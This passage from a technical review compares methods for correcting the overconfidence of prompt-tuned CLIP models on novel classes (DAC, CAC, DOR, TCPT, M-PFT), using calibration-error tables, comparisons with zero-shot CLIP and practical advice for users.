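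DAC may not need a separate factor for each class name. Wang and colleagues also fitted a single temperature for all novel classes, using labelled images that a real user wouldn't have, and CoOp's ECE on those classes fell to 7.56, nearly as low as with DAC.

A user without labelled novel images could fit the temperature on a public dataset such as ImageNet and apply it only when the model predicts a novel class. This would leave confidence in base-class predictions unchanged, but a temperature fitted on other images may not suit the novel classes.

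### Contrast-Aware Calibration

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP*, base the correction on the image as well as the class names. Their method, CAC, compares the cosine similarities that the tuned model and zero-shot CLIP give to the same image. It averages the absolute differences over all N class names:

z = (1/N) Σ_i |s_i,tuned − s_i,zero-shot|

It then computes a factor

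γ = 1.10 · exp(−15 · z)

and squares this factor if it is below 0.9 or above 1. The result multiplies the logit scale. If the cosines differ by 0.03 on average, γ is 0.70, its square is 0.49, and the scale drops to 49. If they don't differ at all, the scale rises to 121. CAC can therefore raise confidence as well as lower it, which lets it correct underconfidence on base classes too.

The table gives average ECE over eleven datasets. Lv and colleagues left out CoOp because its accuracy is low.

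| Learner | Novel, uncorrected | Novel, DAC | Novel, CAC | Base, uncorrected | Base, CAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoOp | 5.44 | 5.70 | 4.24 | 3.60 | 3.05 |
| KgCoOp | 3.98 | 4.11 | 3.85 | 5.87 | 4.10 |
| MaPLe | 7.80 | 5.91 | 5.35 | 2.80 | 2.50 |
| ProGrad | 5.04 | 6.13 | 4.04 | 5.93 | 4.17 |
| PromptSRC | 4.29 | 4.55 | 3.47 | 3.74 | 2.75 |

CAC improves calibration on both halves of the classes for all five learners, but its constants are set by hand and the results depend heavily on them. Changing the 15 to 20 makes four of the five learners worse calibrated on novel classes than with no correction. Changing the 1.10 to 1.00 makes all five worse than with no correction. Lowering the threshold for squaring from 0.9 to 0.85 also makes all five worse, but only slightly. Lv and colleagues report these tests as averages over the same eleven datasets as their main results, so the default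 constants may simply suit those datasets. A user with a new dataset has no labelled novel images on which to check the constants.

If tuning adds 0.03 to every cosine, the probabilities don't change, but z is 0.03 and CAC halves the scale. Subtracting the average change from each difference first would fix this flaw in the formula.

### Adding a term to the training loss

A correction during tuning requires retraining the prompt, but unlike rescaling it can also recover lost accuracy.

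Dynamic Outlier Regularization (DOR), which Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed, holds the text features of other words in place while the prompt learns the base classes. It takes nouns from WordNet, a large English lexical database, removes the base names, and keeps the nouns that zero-shot CLIP rates as most similar to the base names. Each training step draws a random batch of these nouns and adds a penalty to the cross-entropy:

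L = L_ce + λ · (1 − average cosine between each noun's tuned and zero-shot features)

The penalty doesn't act directly on the base names, so they remain freer to move than under KgCoOp's penalty. The nouns don't need to include the actual novel names. Removing those names from the pool raised CoOp's ECE on novel classes only from 6.49 to 6.77. Choosing related nouns helps only a little. In a separate comparison, related nouns gave an ECE of 7.09, random ones 7.33 and the least similar ones 7.72.

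| Learner | Base ECE | Base ECE with DOR | Novel ECE | Novel ECE with DOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 3.07 | 2.67 | 14.58 | 6.49 |
| DePT | 6.04 | 7.67 | 14.58 | 7.50 |
| CoCoOp | 3.60 | 4.22 | 6.14 | 4.02 |
| CoPrompt | 2.56 | 2.96 | 5.96 | 4.69 |
| MaPLe | 2.75 | 2.83 | 5.46 | 4.44 |
| KgCoOp | 5.82 | 6.07 | 4.48 | 3.99 |
| PromptKD | 4.73 | 4.81 | 4.38 | 3.66 |
| PromptSRC | 3.75 | 3.88 | 4.15 | 3.80 |
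| TCP | 4.71 | 4.79 | 4.07 | 3.80 |

*Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines the margin and moment-matching terms from the previous section in a method abbreviated as TCPT. The mean-variance margin loss uses the margins m of the training images:

L_margin = −α · mean(m) + β · variance(m)

The moment-matching loss uses the mean μ and covariance Σ of the base names' text features:

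L_moment = ‖μ_tuned − μ_zero-shot‖² + ‖Σ_tuned − Σ_zero-shot‖²

With both terms, ECE on novel classes falls from 12.45 to 4.79 for CoOp, from 5.76 to 4.23 for MaPLe and from 3.71 to 3.33 for KgCoOp. On base classes it falls from 6.35 to 2.93 for CoOp, from 3.19 to 2.78 for MaPLe and from 6.02 to 5.47 for KgCoOp. CoOp's improvement on base classes is doubtful because its starting value includes what was probably a poor run on FGVCAircraft.

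*M-PFT* (2026) adds the separation and anchoring terms described in the previous section, with weights of 0.4 and 1.4. Over ten datasets, CoOp's ECE falls from 12.63 to 4.75 on novel classes and from 6.82 to 2.94 on base classes, where the starting value again includes the poor run. Averaged over nine learners, ECE falls from 5.98 to 3.86 on novel classes and from 4.54 to 3.85 on base classes. TCPT performs about as well in the same tests, averaging 4.21 on novel classes and 3.73 on base classes. For MaPLe, the extra terms add only about two thousandths of a second to each training batch.

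### Corrected models against zero-shot CLIP

Papers on corrections mostly compare the corrected model with the uncorrected one. The comparison with zero-shot CLIP matters more to a user, because zero-shot CLIP needs no tuning or correction. The table compares CoOp with zero-shot CLIP on novel classes, using each source's own zero-shot figures. The M-PFT row excludes ImageNet.

| Correction | CoOp's ECE, corrected | Zero-shot ECE | CoOp's accuracy, corrected | Zero-shot accuracy |
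|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAC | 7.00 | 4.43 | same as uncorrected | – |
| DOR | 6.49 | 4.61 | 72.01 | 74.32 |
| TCPT | 4.79 | 4.43 | 69.28 | 74.30 |
| M-PFT | 4.75 | 4.65 | 72.68 | 74.92 |

None of the four methods makes CoOp better calibrated than zero-shot CLIP on average, and CoOp also remains less accurate. However, both 2026 methods bring its ECE below zero-shot CLIP's on most datasets. TCPT does so on seven of eleven, and M-PFT's loss does so on eight of ten, with FGVCAircraft accounting for most of the excess on the other two.

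DAC has a weaker record. In the 2024 study, it reduced calibration errors, but CoOp, CoCoOp and MaPLe still had a higher average ECE than zero-shot CLIP, as they had before the correction. The other four learners had a lower average ECE than zero-shot CLIP even without DAC.

The training losses bring some learners' ECE below zero-shot CLIP's. DOR does this for CoCoOp and MaPLe, and M-PFT's loss does it for CoCoOp, MaPLe and ProDA. With M-PFT's loss, MaPLe is also more accurate than zero-shot CLIP, at 76.10 per cent compared with 74.92, but only because of EuroSAT; the two are level over the other nine datasets.

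The baseline is harder to beat on SigLIP. The untuned model has an ECE of 3.22 on novel classes, while the nine learners average 3.69 with M-PFT's loss. Only HiCroPL, at 2.92, has a lower ECE than the untuned model, and its ECE was even lower without the loss (2.77).

### How corrections fail

A correction may be too weak where calibration error is largest. On FGVCAircraft, DAC lowers CoOp's ECE from 28.44 to 17.38, still more than two and a half times zero-shot CLIP's 6.55. With the TCPT and M-PFT losses, CoOp's ECE is 10.64 and 12.56, respectively. With either loss, CoOp classifies about 31 per cent of the novel aircraft correctly, compared with 36 per cent for zero-shot CLIP.

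The same method can worsen calibration when there was little error to correct. In *M-PFT*'s tests, DAC raised MMRL's ECE on novel classes from 3.72 to 4.95, and TCPT raised it to 6.10. The paper describes DAC's result as overcorrection, which would mean MMRL became underconfident, but ECE alone doesn't distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence. Lv and colleagues also found that DAC worsened calibration for four of five learners, whereas the 2024 study found small improvements for the same four. DAC's benefit for learners other than CoOp is therefore uncertain.

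Some of DAC's apparent successes and failures in *M-PFT* come from mixing training runs. The paper's DAC results for the seven older learners match the 2024 study's, but its results without DAC differ for KgCoOp and ProDA. In the 2024 study, DAC barely changed KgCoOp's ECE over the same ten datasets, from 4.62 to 4.57. *M-PFT* lists 3.90 without DAC, so DAC appears to make calibration worse. For ProDA, *M-PFT* lists 9.03 without DAC and 4.15 with it, but the 2024 runs started at 4.54, so the actual improvement was much smaller. DAC's results for MMRL and HiCroPL don't have this problem because the 2024 study didn't include those learners.

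Corrections aimed at novel classes can also worsen calibration on base classes. DOR raises base-class ECE from 3.60 to 4.22 for CoCoOp and from 6.04 to 7.67 for DePT. Base ECE rises for eight of Wang and colleagues' nine learners, in most cases by less than half a point, although they say that DOR avoids a trade-off between base and novel classes. ZS-Norm and Penalty, two 2024 methods that keep a tuned model's logits close to zero-shot CLIP's, worsen base calibration much more. In the TCPT paper's tests on CoOp, ZS-Norm lowers novel-class ECE from 12.45 to 7.14 but raises base-class ECE from 6.35 to 13.48, while Penalty lowers novel-class ECE to 5.20 and raises base-class ECE to 9.27.

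A good result on one dataset is weak evidence that a correction is safe. Density-ratio calibration, which adjusts confidence using each image's similarity to labelled base images, lowered CoOp's ECE on ImageNet's novel classes from 10.69 to 8.08. But it raised the average over all eleven datasets in the 2024 study from 13.84 to 15.23. Its worst result was for ProGrad on EuroSAT, where ECE rose from 7.40 to 69.06. The study had set aside only 20 labelled images for fitting corrections on that dataset.

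DAC also fails to correct some overconfidence that the standard test can't detect. If base names are also on the list, the model may confidently give a novel image a base name, as in the earlier wind farm example. DAC leaves the scale at 100 for base names, so it wouldn't lower the confidence of that answer.

### An order of decisions

The simplest option is to keep zero-shot CLIP for the novel names and use the tuned prompt only for the base names. This makes sense whenever tuning hasn't improved accuracy on novel classes, which is usually the case for CoOp. A user without labelled novel images can estimate whether it has by tuning on half of the base classes and comparing the tuned model with zero-shot CLIP on the other half. The estimate may be too pessimistic about tuning, because the trial prompt learns from fewer classes than the final one will.

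Using two prompts is straightforward if the user knows whether an image belongs to a base or a novel class. Otherwise the system has to determine this first, as in the open-world remedy described earlier. Putting the tuned logits for base names and the zero-shot logits for novel names into one softmax is riskier, because if tuning has shifted all the base logits upwards, the model will predict base names too often.

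If tuning should also improve results on novel classes, the next option is a different prompt learner. In *M-PFT*'s tests, uncorrected HiCroPL is more accurate and better calibrated on novel classes than both zero-shot CLIP and every corrected version of CoOp. Its accuracy advantage doesn't depend on EuroSAT. The evidence for HiCroPL comes from one paper, but three groups have tested PromptSRC, and all found it at least as well calibrated as zero-shot CLIP on novel classes.

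A user who has to keep a poorly calibrated learner can correct its confidence. If retraining is possible, M-PFT's loss has the best results for CoOp, and DOR is a reasonable alternative. If retraining isn't possible, the user can apply DAC, but it won't restore lost accuracy. A learner that is already about as well calibrated as zero-shot CLIP is better left alone.

After any of these changes, the user should measure accuracy and the signed gap again on base and novel classes, and compare them with zero-shot CLIP on the same images. Labelling 200 novel images gives accuracy with a standard error of at most 3.5 points. That is enough to tell whether a 15-point gap has gone, but choosing between two corrections that differ by one point would take thousands of labels. If no novel labels are available, the user can again use the base classes left out of tuning as a stand-in, applying the same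 correction to the prompt tuned without them.
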